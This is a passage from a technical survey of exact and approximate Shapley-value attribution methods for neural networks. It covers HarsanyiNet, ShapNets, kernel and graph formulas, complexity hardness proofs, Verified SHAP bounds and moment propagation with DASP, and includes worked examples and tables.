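The product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a zero baseline, has a single dividend of 1 that belongs to all three features, so each gets a third.

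In general the formula doesn't reduce the computation, because n features have 2ⁿ − 1 dividends and finding them takes as many model runs as the original definition. It helps if nearly all the dividends are zero and the nonzero ones are known in advance.

### HarsanyiNet

*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) presents a network whose design guarantees this condition. Every internal unit has its own set of input features. Features outside the set have no effect on the unit, and if any feature inside the set takes its baseline value, the unit outputs zero. Each unit therefore has exactly one dividend, equal to its output. The network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of all its units, so the Shapley values can be calculated from a single run. Each unit's weighted output is divided equally among the features in its set, and a feature's Shapley value is the sum of the shares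 it receives.

Such a unit computes a weighted sum of a few units in the previous layer, its children. It multiplies the sum by 1 if all its children are non-zero and by 0 otherwise, then applies a ReLU. The unit's set is the union of its children's sets. If any feature in that set takes its baseline value, at least one child outputs zero, so the unit does too.

Training chooses the children as well as the weights. Each possible child has a trainable number and counts as a child if that number is positive. This on-off choice has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

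A small HarsanyiNet can match the example, ReLU(2a − b), on all four coalitions. One unit depends on a and outputs ReLU(2a). A second has both features as children, outputs ReLU(b) if neither is zero, and enters the sum with weight −1. At (1, 1) the units contribute 2 and −1, so the Shapley values are again 1.5 and −0.5. The two networks can differ on other inputs. At a = 0.2 and b = 1, the HarsanyiNet outputs 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, while the original outputs 0. The HarsanyiNet is also discontinuous, since with b = 1, raising a from zero to a tiny positive number lowers the output from 0 to nearly −1.

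Chen, Lou and colleagues compared the scores with Shapley values computed by brute force for the same network. On three datasets with 8 to 12 features, the typical error was below one ten-millionth, which is rounding error. On the census data, the error was 0.70 for DeepSHAP and 0.27 for FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict Shapley values. The sampling methods needed thousands of runs to come close.

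Brute force is impossible for whole images, so they varied only 12 features and held the others at their real values. They also compared whole-image scores with estimates from permutation sampling. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the difference fell from 0.017 to 0.012 when they doubled the samples from 5,000 to 10,000. Sampling error alone would fall by the same factor of √2, so the remaining difference probably comes from the sampling.

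In these image tests, the "features" to which the HarsanyiNet attributes its output are locations on a grid produced by an ordinary convolutional layer, not pixels. The grid is 14 by 14 for MNIST. For a harder task with 102 kinds of flowers, the HarsanyiNet took its input from an intermediate layer of a pretrained VGG16. It classified 95.5% of the flowers correctly, compared with 97.9% for a ResNet-50. Each training pass through the image data took about twice as long as for an ordinary network of the same size.

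A HarsanyiNet can represent no more dividends than it has units. Chen, Lou and colleagues argue that this is enough because ordinary networks have few large dividends, and they found only a few in the networks they examined. However, they used only 8 to 12 features or image regions, so it is unclear how many dividends matter among thousands of pixels. The design does not limit coalition size, which is an advantage because Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues found that large coalitions matter in neural networks.

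### Shapley Explanation Networks

The earlier design of Wang, Wang and Inouye limits the size of its building block, a small network that takes only two to four features as input. That is few enough to run the network on every coalition and calculate the Shapley values directly from their definition. The Shallow ShapNet adds up the outputs of many such blocks. Shapley values are linear, so adding up the blocks' values gives the exact Shapley values of the whole network.

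A Deep ShapNet stacks the blocks, so each layer takes the previous layer's attributions as input. It can represent interactions among many features, but the final scores are no longer exact. They still satisfy completeness, and a feature at its baseline still gets a score of zero. Both versions take roughly four times as much computation as an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters.

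Chen, Lou and colleagues trained both versions alongside HarsanyiNet on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The errors below are again for 12 features per image.

| Network | MNIST accuracy | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarsanyiNet | 99.16% | 0.0000001 | 89.34% | 0.00000007 |
| Shallow ShapNet | 40.18% | 0.0000004 | 20.48% | 0.0000002 |
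| Deep ShapNet | 93.85% | 0.891 | 73.51% | 0.409 |

The shallow version gives exact attributions but is useless on images. The deep version's reported accuracy depends on the set-up. Wang and colleagues themselves reported 99.50% and 82.06%, slightly better than a comparable convolutional network. Chen, Lou and colleagues ran the published code ten times and kept the best result.

ShapNets may not be worth using on small tabular datasets. In Wang and colleagues' own tests on a yeast dataset and a breast cancer dataset, a plain additive model was more accurate than either ShapNet, and the additive model's Shapley values require no special architecture.

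### Kernel models and Gaussian processes

Some of the fastest exact formulas apply to models that are not neural networks. A kernel model compares the input with every training example and predicts a weighted sum of the similarities. In the most common version, the similarity is a product with one factor per feature. Each factor equals 1 when the two values match and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The dividends can all be nonzero, but the product structure makes them easy to sum.

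Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, give the formula. Suppose the value of a coalition is a product, in which feature j contributes the factor uⱼ if it is present and ũⱼ if it is absent. Let every feature arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, which puts them in a random order. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature is already present with probability t, independently of the rest. Its average factor is then (1 − t)ũⱼ + tuⱼ, and the average of the product is the product of the averages:

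$$\phi_i=(u_i-\tilde u_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}\bigl[(1-t)\,\tilde u_j+t\,u_j\bigr]\,dt$$

A single integral replaces the sum over 2ⁿ coalitions. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, every present factor is 1 and every absent factor is 0, so the integrand is t² and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/3. With n features, the integrand is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature computes the integral exactly from the integrand's values at ⌈n/2⌉ points.

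Far fewer points than the exact calculation uses are usually enough, and the method calculates in advance how many will keep the error of every score below a chosen limit. The largest test used a survival model for brain tumour patients whose inputs were 396,065 measurements of DNA methylation, a chemical marking on DNA. The exact calculation used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. With a permitted error of one millionth, it took about 50 points and 0.36 seconds. Sampling has no comparable shortcut, because the number of draws it needs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

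The formula covers any model that is a weighted sum of products with one factor per feature, including decision trees. An extension covers tensor networks. The formula also determines which scale of the output can be explained. For logistic regression, this is the odds of an outcome rather than its probability, because only the odds are such a product.

The first exact method for product kernels, presented in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025), could remove a feature only by setting its factor to 1. This requires no background data, and the computing time grows only with the square of the number of features. But a factor of 1 means a perfect match, so an absent feature is treated as identical to every training example at once, which is impossible for any real value. The scores are therefore exact for a value function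 that does not correspond to running the model on any input. *QuadraSHAP* also accepts an ordinary baseline or background data, though using background data multiplies the computation by the number of records.

For kernels without a product structure, only part of the calculation has a formula. *RKHS-SHAP* (2021) estimates the value of each coalition directly from the kernel, but then computes the Shapley values with the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP, so it also has too many coalitions to evaluate.

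A Gaussian process is a kernel model that predicts a probability distribution instead of a single number. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that models the output as a sum of components, one for each subset of features. With a suitable value function, these components are the dividends. The same kind of recursion sums them and gives a mean and a variance for every Shapley value. With 22 features, the computation took 0.62 seconds, while brute force needed more than 2,600 seconds for the means alone.

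This variance comes from the model's uncertainty about the function it has learned, so, unlike sampling error, it does not shrink with more computation. In a model of building energy use, two features had similar average scores, but one score was much more uncertain than the other, which a single number per feature would not have shown. The method works only with the special additive kernel, so the developer has to choose the model with the explanation in mind.

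### Formulas for networks already in use

Bias-free networks, HarsanyiNets and ShapNets all require training a new network. Their exact attributions explain the new network and apply to the original only if both compute the same function, which is not guaranteed. For at least 1.44% of the ImageNet test images, only one of the two versions of ResNet-50 has the correct category in its top five predictions. Even networks that give the same answers can rely on different features. A bank that wants to explain its loan decisions with such a formula therefore has to use the new network to make them.

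Many graph neural networks are an exception because they already have the necessary structure. The input might be a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as connections. In each layer, every node updates its list of numbers using its neighbours' lists, so after three layers a node's numbers depend only on its neighbourhood, the nodes within three steps. In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) consider networks that add up or average the final numbers of all nodes and apply one linear layer. The output is then a sum of terms that each depend on a single neighbourhood, and every coalition that does not fit inside one neighbourhood has a dividend of zero.

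For a molecule with 30 atoms, Muschalik and colleagues' method, GraphSHAP-IQ, calculated the exact Shapley values with 7,693 model runs instead of more than a billion. It needs no retraining and uses an ordinary baseline, the average of the node features over the graph. The reduction in runs is smaller when neighbourhoods are larger, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the size of the largest one. The reduction also depends on the network's last step being linear. Muschalik and colleagues found that a deeper output network creates interactions between distant nodes, so the dividends outside the neighbourhoods are no longer zero.

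Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have neither kind of structure. Their attention layers connect each position in a text to many others at once, so a neighbourhood soon covers the whole input. Removing the biases would not make them homogeneous either, because no single k fits both their normalization layers and the connections that bypass those layers. Normalization layers rescale their inputs to a standard size, so doubling the input leaves their output unchanged, while the bypass connections pass the doubling on.

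Integrated Gradients on transformers therefore still relies on numerical integration. *LIG* (2026), which applies the method to individual layers of the language model BERT, typically uses 32 points on the line. *IG-Lens* (2026) sums differences between neighbouring points, so the intermediate values cancel and the shares of a predicted word's probability add up exactly. But it assigns these shares to the transformer's layers, not to the input words.

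## Why exact values are hard to compute, and how they can be bounded

Most networks in use have none of the structures that allow the exact formulas in the previous section. For a general network, complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no method can compute exact Shapley values quickly in every case.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. Going through all 2ⁿ coalitions takes far longer. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, such as whether any input makes a logical formula true. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching counting questions, such as how many inputs make the formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in #P. Knowing the number of solutions also tells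 us whether any exist, so #P-hard problems are at least as hard as those in NP. Most theorists believe that no fast algorithms exist for #P-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

### Attribution as counting

In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) give a short argument that exact Shapley values are #P-hard. Take a classifier f that outputs 0 or 1 for n yes-or-no features, and use all 2ⁿ possible inputs as background data. By completeness, the attributions for an input x sum to f(x) minus the average output. The average output is the number of inputs the classifier accepts, divided by 2ⁿ. Rearranging gives

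$$\#\{\text{accepted inputs}\}=2^n\Bigl(f(x)-\sum_i\phi_i\Bigr)$$

For the majority vote of three features at (1, 1, 1), each Shapley value is 1/6, so the three values sum to 1/2. Subtracting this sum from the output, 1, and multiplying by the number of possible inputs, 8, gives 4, which is the number of inputs with a majority of ones. A neural network can represent any logical formula, so a fast way to compute its Shapley values would also be a fast way to count the solutions of any logical formula.

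Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved a converse in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*. If the features are independent, anyone who can compute a model's average output quickly can also compute its Shapley values quickly. Let each feature keep its real value with probability t and otherwise take a random background value. A given coalition of k features then occurs with probability tᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the average output is

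$$A(t)=\sum_{k=0}^{n}V_k\,t^k(1-t)^{n-k}$$

where V_k is the total value of all coalitions of size k. Computing A(t) for n + 1 different values of t gives n + 1 linear equations, which determine every V_k. Doing this once with feature i present and once with it absent gives all the totals that the Shapley formula needs for that feature.

The average output is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, so their Shapley values are easy too. It is #P-hard for logistic regression, and therefore for networks with sigmoid units, which squash a weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1. (The exact formula for logistic regression in the previous section applies to the odds, and the hardness result to the probability.)

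Changing the weights of the coalitions doesn't make exact values much easier to compute. The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value, gives all coalitions equal weight. Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025) show in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* that it can be computed from only two average outputs, instead of the about 2n used for the Shapley value. But they also show that computing Banzhaf values is as hard as computing the average output, so both are hard for the same models.

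### Approximation can be hard too

Arenas and colleagues also show that Shapley values can be hard to approximate. For formulas that list alternatives, such as "a and b, or c and not d", no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed relative error below 100%, even with random draws, under a standard assumption. To see why, take such a formula F and add a new feature x as one more alternative, so that the output is always 1 when x is true. The Shapley value of x is then zero exactly when F was already true for every input, and checking that is as hard as any problem in NP. An algorithm that guaranteed an estimate within, say, 50% of the true score would return zero exactly when the score is zero, so it would also determine whether F is always true. Under similar assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always determine which of two features has the higher score.

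Sampling is consistent with this because it guarantees only a bound on absolute error. If a network's output lies between 0 and 1, a feature's contribution in a random order lies between −1 and 1. The standard error after 10,000 orders is at most 0.01, however many features there are. That is enough to detect a score of 0.3 but not to distinguish a score of 0.0001 from zero.

### A fixed baseline does not remove the difficulty

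The counting argument needs background data. With a single baseline, the attributions sum to the difference between two outputs. Computing that difference takes only two runs of the network, so the sum doesn't give a count. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that, even then, computing the attributions is hard for sigmoid networks and for recurrent ReLU networks, which process their input one symbol at a time.

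Their proof uses weighted voting. Each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. With votes of 4, 4 and 1 and a quota of 6, the third player is powerless: it never changes the result, so its Shapley value is zero. With many players, finding out whether a player is powerless means checking whether any combination of the others falls short of the quota by no more than that player's votes, which is as hard as any problem in NP. A sigmoid unit with large weights closely approximates such a vote when the input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros. A powerless player then gets a score near zero, and any other player gets a score above a threshold that is easy to calculate.

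This is NP-hardness, which is formally weaker than the #P-hardness with background data. The hardness also depends on the definition of attribution. A single sigmoid unit's Shapley values are hard to compute, but its Integrated Gradients attributions have the simple formula given in the previous section.

The difficulty also depends on the value function. For a single decision tree, Marzouk and colleagues list polynomial-time algorithms for a fixed baseline and for the marginal value function, but the conditional version is NP-hard when the distribution is an ordinary dataset. Averaging the outputs of many trees preserves the fast algorithms because Shapley values are linear. Having the trees vote on a class breaks this linearity and makes the problem hard even with a fixed baseline.

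### Tensor trains and narrow binarised networks

Exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for some restricted models. A model with discrete features can be written as a huge table with one output for each possible input. A tensor network represents such a table as many small tables joined by sums over shared indices. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proves that computing Shapley values is #P-hard for general tensor networks but takes only polynomial time for tensor trains, whose small tables form a chain.

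In a tensor train, each feature value selects a matrix, and the output is the product of the selected matrices. The average over coalitions then becomes a product of averages, as it did for the product kernels in the previous section. On its four coalitions, ReLU(2a − b) at (1, 1) is a very small tensor train, in which the matrices are single numbers. Feature a contributes the factor 0 if absent and 1 if present, and b contributes 2 if absent and 1 if present. The products are 0, 2, 0 and 1, as they should be. If b is present with probability t, its average factor is 2 − t, so

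$$\phi_a=(1-0)\int_0^1(2-t)\,dt=1.5,\qquad \phi_b=(1-2)\int_0^1 t\,dt=-0.5$$

Larger trains need larger matrices, but the calculation stays polynomial in their size. It also runs well in parallel, because a computer can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on.

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz convert binarised neural networks into tensor trains. In a binarised network, all weights and activations are −1 or +1. A neuron switches on when at least R of its inputs match the signs of its weights, and they treat a network as sparse when R is small. They found that limiting only the depth does not help, since a network with a single hidden layer can encode formulas whose solutions are hard to count. Limiting the width makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but the exponent can grow with the width. Limiting both the width W and the threshold R is better,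 because the conversion takes time proportional to Rᵂ times a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs.

An algorithm that reads the features one by one has to keep a running count for each first-layer neuron, up to that neuron's threshold. The term Rᵂ is roughly the number of possible combinations of these counts. With R = 5, this is about 10 million for a width of 10 and a 70-digit number for a width of 100. Since ordinary networks are often hundreds or thousands of units wide, the result is more useful for designing a narrow network than for explaining an existing one.

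Another option is to fit a tensor network to an existing model and explain the network instead of the model. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025) do this in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, and report results 25 to 1,000 times faster than a version of KernelSHAP for interactions, at similar accuracy. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) arranges the tensor network along a graph and needs no runs of the original model after fitting. Both methods calculate exact Shapley values for the fitted tensor network, but the accuracy of these values for the original model depends on the fit. Neither method adds the sampled correction that TreeMSR uses to remove a surrogate's bias.

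### Bounding the coalitions in groups

A hardness proof concerns the worst networks of each size, so an algorithm could still be fast on many of the networks people train. In a linear model, for example, a feature contributes the same amount to every coalition, so one coalition is enough to compute its value. An ordinary network may behave almost as simply over large groups of coalitions.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses existing techniques for proving safety properties of neural networks to compute lower and upper bounds that are guaranteed to enclose the Shapley value. The algorithm then narrows the gap until the user stops it or the bounds meet.

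To explain feature i, the algorithm sorts the coalitions of the other features into branches. A branch fixes some of these features as present and some as absent, and leaves the rest undecided. The first branch leaves all of these features undecided, so it contains every coalition.

For each branch, the algorithm computes limits on the marginal contribution of feature i, which is the change in output when i joins a coalition. It does this by bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single values. An undecided feature can take any value between its baseline and its real value. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights, and the upper limit does the reverse. The algorithm applies each ReLU to both ends of its input range. With background data, it computes limits for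 each record and averages them.

The branch also has a weight, the total Shapley weight of its coalitions. If the branch fixes s features, r of them as present, the weight is

$$\Lambda=\frac{r!\,(s-r)!}{(s+1)!}$$

This is the probability that, in a random order, the r present features come before i and the s − r absent ones come after it. The undecided features don't affect it, so the algorithm can weight a branch of a billion coalitions without listing them. Multiplying each branch's limits by its weight and adding up the results gives limits on the Shapley value:

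$$\sum_B\Lambda_B\,\Delta_B^{\min}\;\le\;\phi_i\;\le\;\sum_B\Lambda_B\,\Delta_B^{\max}$$

If the gap is too wide, the algorithm splits a branch by choosing an undecided feature and making it present in one half and absent in the other.

In ReLU(2a − b), the marginal contribution of feature a is ReLU(2 − b) − ReLU(−b). In the first branch, before any split, b can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second is always 0. The Shapley value of a therefore lies between 1 and 2. Splitting on b gives two branches of weight 1/2. The contribution is 2 when b is absent and 1 when b is present, so the lower and upper bounds both become (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

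The limits can be too loose, as feature b shows. Its contribution is ReLU(2a − 1) − ReLU(2a), with a between 0 and 1, and it lies between −1 and 0. Bounding the terms separately gives 0 to 1 for the first and 0 to 2 for the second, so the limits on their difference are −2 and 1. These are too loose because they ignore that both terms depend on the same a. Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by using linear functions of the input as limits instead of fixed numbers. The first term is at least 2a − 1 and at most a, while the second is exactly 2a. The difference is therefore between −1 and −a, which gives the true range without a split.

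In a branch where every ReLU stays either on or off, the network is linear and the two limits are equal. The algorithm then doesn't need to split that branch further, however many coalitions it contains. In the worst case, it has to split until every branch holds a single coalition, which takes exponential time, as the hardness results suggest.

The full program reduces computation in two more ways. It bounds the network's output instead of each feature's contribution, so all features can share the same branches. It also prioritizes the branches that add most to the gap, and splits each one on the feature to which the output may be most sensitive.

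### How far the method reaches

Boetius and colleagues studied a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST. They divided an image of a 2 into 64 square patches, or superpixels, and explained the network's score for the digit 4. The 64 patches form 2⁶⁴ coalitions, more than 10¹⁹. The upper and lower bounds were close enough to show a pattern after 25 seconds, and they met after 34 seconds.

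This was a favourable case. Boetius and colleagues found that the output was constant across many coalitions, and the algorithm never had to split a branch down to a single coalition. The zero baseline probably helped a lot. Much of an MNIST image is black, and adding a black patch to a coalition changes nothing because the patch is identical to the baseline.

They also trained networks on tabular datasets and explained ten predictions for each, using 100 background records. The table gives median times in seconds. "Within 10%" means half the gap between the limits is at most 10% of the network's output for every feature. A dash means the program ran out of memory or exceeded ten minutes.

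| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German credit | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Credit default | 23 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Automobile | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel plates | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
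| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

Plain enumeration was faster up to 2²⁰ coalitions, then ran out of graphics memory, a limit of the software and hardware as much as of the approach. If its 9 seconds for 20 features doubled with each extra feature, enumeration would take about 290 seconds for 25 features, close to the 316 seconds of Verified SHAP. This comparison is rough because the networks differ in size. Verified SHAP has a much clearer advantage when computing approximate bounds for larger problems. At the same rate, enumeration would need more than two and a half hours for 30 features and about 300,000 years for 60.

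Limits within 10% of the output can be too wide to be useful. If 60 features shared the output equally, each would score less than 2% of it, and the limits could not establish whether a score was positive or negative. In a longer run on one Sonar prediction, the limits narrowed to within 1.13% of the output after 400 seconds, which is still too wide to rank features of similar importance.

Verified SHAP found no tight limits for the hepatitis C (28 features), lung cancer (56) and online news (58) datasets, although the lung cancer network had only two hidden layers of four units each. On the Sonar network, which had more features and two layers of 32 units, the method reached the 10% level in 13 seconds. The number of features and the size of the network therefore don't predict the running time well. The width of the first limits is a much better predictor. Across the tabular networks, it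 had a correlation of 0.956 with the number of branches needed to reach 10%, on logarithmic scales, so a user can often tell early that the method won't find tight limits.

Boetius and colleagues think the running time depends on how complicated a function the network has learned. They trained networks with 1 to 32,768 hidden units on the mushroom data. Almost all of the networks classified perfectly, and the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. Curved activation functions took longer. With eight hidden units, computing exact values took 25 seconds for ReLU, but 70 for Swish and 670 for tanh, which are both curved.

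Better bound propagation would do the most to tighten the limits. On three small datasets, bound propagation caused nearly all the looseness in the first limits, and letting undecided features take values between absent and present caused hardly any. Simple ranges were faster than linear limits whenever the program could reach exact values, but on Sonar they left an uncertainty of 28.77%, compared with 1.13% for linear limits.

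### Checking the sampling methods

Exact values for networks with more than 20 features also let researchers measure the error of sampling methods directly. Boetius and colleagues compared three of these methods, using the dataset mean as the baseline. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as earlier tests on smaller problems had found. TreeMSR's results varied widely between datasets. It had done well in earlier tests on problems with many features, but those tests used tree models, so they are weak evidence about neural networks. The networks Boetius and colleagues used were still small, with at most three hidden layers of 64 units, and the methods could rank differently on larger ones.

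In a separate test with background data, Boetius and colleagues gave KernelSHAP and TreeMSR as many samples as the graphics memory allowed. Neither matched the accuracy of Verified SHAP on the mushroom, credit default or automobile data. They argue that sampling also loses much of its speed advantage when a user wants to know the error, because estimating it requires repeated runs. A hundred runs of KernelSHAP on the mushroom data took 346 seconds, while computing the exact values took 25. But a hundred runs is more than necessary. Twenty would take about 70 seconds, and Covert and Lee's method estimates the variance within a single run, which takes about 3.5 seconds. This statistical estimate of the error is enough for most purposes, but Verified SHAP gives bounds that are guaranteed to contain the true value.

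## Propagating means and variances instead of drawing samples

The bounds in the previous section can be loose because a range records only the extreme values of a quantity, however rarely they occur. Moment propagation carries a mean and a variance through the network instead. It starts from the distribution of a random input, such as a random coalition, and applies a formula at each layer to get the means and variances for the next layer. One pass estimates the average output, while a sampling method would need many runs. The estimate has no sampling error, but it is biased in most networks and has no guaranteed bounds.

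### The rules for one layer

A linear layer computes z = Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases. Let μ be the list of input means and Σ the matrix of covariances. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive if they tend to rise together. The diagonal of Σ holds the variances. The outputs of the layer then have

$$\mathbb{E}[z]=W\mu+b,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}[z]=W\Sigma W^{\top}$$

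These rules are exact for any distribution of the inputs. A version that takes less computation drops the covariances, multiplies each variance by its squared weight, and adds up the results.

For a ReLU, the mean and variance of the input are not enough, because the average output depends on how much of the distribution lies below zero. The usual remedy is to assume that the input Z is Gaussian, with mean m and standard deviation s. Write Z = m + sU, where U is a standard Gaussian with density φ, and let Φ(u) be the probability that U is below u. The ReLU is on when U is above −m/s, so

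$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)]=\int_{-m/s}^{\infty}(m+su)\,\varphi(u)\,du=m\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right)+s\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right)$$

The last step uses the fact that the integral of uφ(u) from any point a to infinity is φ(a). With m = s = 1, the formula gives 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083. Applying the ReLU to the mean gives 1. The true average is higher because the ReLU replaces negative values with zeros.

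The same kind of integral gives the mean square, (m² + s²)Φ(m/s) + msφ(m/s), and subtracting the squared mean gives the variance, which is 0.751 here. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published such formulas for several activation functions in 1999.

### Where the error enters

If the network's input is Gaussian, the estimated mean output is exact for a network with one hidden layer, but generally not for deeper networks. With one hidden layer, each hidden unit receives a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs, which is itself Gaussian, and the mean output is a weighted sum of the units' means.

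If a network has a single standard Gaussian input x and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), each hidden unit has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. One of the two is always zero, so their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. A unit in the second layer receives either their difference or their sum.

| Second-layer unit | True mean | Variances only | With the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
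| ReLU(h₁ − h₂) | 0.399 | 0.329 | 0.399 |
| ReLU(h₁ + h₂) | 0.798 | 0.871 | 0.824 |

The difference h₁ − h₂ equals x, which has variance 1. Ignoring the covariance between h₁ and h₂ gives a variance of 0.682 and a mean that is too low. Including the covariance gives the exact answer, because x is Gaussian.

The sum h₁ + h₂ is |x|, which is never negative, so the covariance isn't enough here. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as |x| is below zero about 9% of the time. The formula sets those negative values to zero, which raises the estimate to 0.824.

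*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) shows that both kinds of error can be arbitrarily large. One of its example networks copies an input of variance 1 to m hidden units and averages the copies. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1, but a method that ignores covariances treats the copies as independent and calculates 1/m.

Another of their networks has a hidden unit that is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and an output that is α if the unit exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The output is therefore always 0. But a Gaussian with the unit's mean and variance, both 1, exceeds 3 with probability 2.3%, so the estimated mean output is 0.023α. This error can be made arbitrarily large by increasing α.

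Such networks are unusual. In a wide layer, each unit adds up many small contributions. If no contribution dominates and they depend only weakly on each other, the sum is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

### Exact covariances

Keeping the covariances requires a formula for the covariance of two ReLU outputs. Earlier methods assumed that the input means were zero or the variances small, or they used a series. If C is the covariance of the two inputs, the series begins

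$$\operatorname{Cov}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_1),\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_2)]=p_1p_2\,C+\tfrac12\,q_1q_2\,C^2+\dots$$

where pᵢ = Φ(mᵢ/sᵢ) is the probability that unit i is on and qᵢ = φ(mᵢ/sᵢ)/sᵢ is the density of its input at zero. For h₁ and h₂, the inputs x and −x have covariance −1. The first term gives −0.25, the first two give −0.170, and the exact value is −0.159.

Kuang and Lin derived the exact covariance between an activation function's outputs for any pair of jointly Gaussian inputs. Their formulas cover the ReLU, the similar but smooth GELU, the sine and two other activation functions. They also cover layers with a bypass connection that adds the layer's input to its output, which also require the covariance between the input and the activation.

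They also proved how fast the error shrinks as the input becomes less variable. They measured the error as the largest difference in the average of any test function whose first four derivatives are at most 1 in size. Matching the means and covariances removes the leading terms of this error. Halving the input's standard deviation therefore reduces the error of moment matching to about a sixteenth, but reduces the error of replacing each activation with its tangent only to about a quarter. The result holds for any fixed number of layers.

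The proof doesn't cover the ReLU, because it requires activation functions with four bounded derivatives. It also applies only to small input variances, whereas a coalition switches features all the way between their baselines and their actual values. The accuracy for attribution therefore has to be measured.

Kuang and Lin tested large variances on 36 random networks. For each method, they computed the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) from a Gaussian with the true mean and covariance. The tangent method's median divergence was about 340 times that of their own method. They did not test large networks, and their formulas do not extend to softmax, which transformers use to compute attention weights. Exact moments for attention layers appear to be an open problem.

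### Treating a coalition as a distribution

Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), the method that Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) presented in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, applies moment propagation to attribution. In a random order of n features, feature i is equally likely to find 0, 1, 2 or any other number of features already present, up to n − 1. Its Shapley value is therefore a plain average over coalition sizes:

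$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{|S|=k}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{|S|=k}\bigl[v(S)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here S is a random coalition of k of the other n − 1 features. Moment propagation can estimate each of the two expectations, because each is an average output over random inputs. The idea of replacing an enumeration of coalitions with their expected contribution came from a 2008 method for weighted voting, the problem that made exact values hard to compute in the previous section.

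With a baseline of zero, feature j adds wⱼxⱼ to a first-layer unit if it is present and nothing if it is absent. Let c̄ and τ² be the mean and variance of these contributions across the n − 1 other features. For a random coalition of size k, the unit's input then has

$$\text{mean}=k\bar c,\qquad \text{variance}=k\,\tau^2\,\frac{n-1-k}{n-2}$$

plus any bias. The fraction corrects for drawing features without replacement. It reaches zero at k = n − 1, where every feature is present and nothing is left to chance.

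DASP treats this input as Gaussian and passes its mean and variance through the remaining layers. It then switches feature i on by adding wᵢxᵢ to the mean, and repeats the pass. The difference between the two mean outputs is the feature's contribution at size k, and the average over k is its attribution.

Adding a third input to the running example shows the steps. Take ReLU(2a − b + c) at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero. In a coalition of size 0, no other feature is present, and a raises the output from 0 to 2. At size 2, b and c cancel, so a again contributes 2. At size 1, the coalition contains either b, which adds −1 to the ReLU's input, or c, which adds 1. The true average contribution of a is 1.5, but DASP replaces the two values with a Gaussian of mean 0 and variance 1. This gives a mean output of 0.399 without a and 2.008 with it, a difference of 1.610. The DASP score for a is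 (2 + 1.610 + 2)/3 = 1.870, compared with an exact value of 1.833.

| Feature | Exact Shapley value | DASP |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.833 | 1.870 |
| b | −0.667 | −0.653 |
| c | 0.833 | 0.915 |
| Sum | 2 | 2.132 |

The scores no longer satisfy completeness, and the gap of 0.132 is a useful warning of error. A Gaussian is a crude approximation at size 1, where there are only two possible values. The approximation should improve with dozens or hundreds of features.

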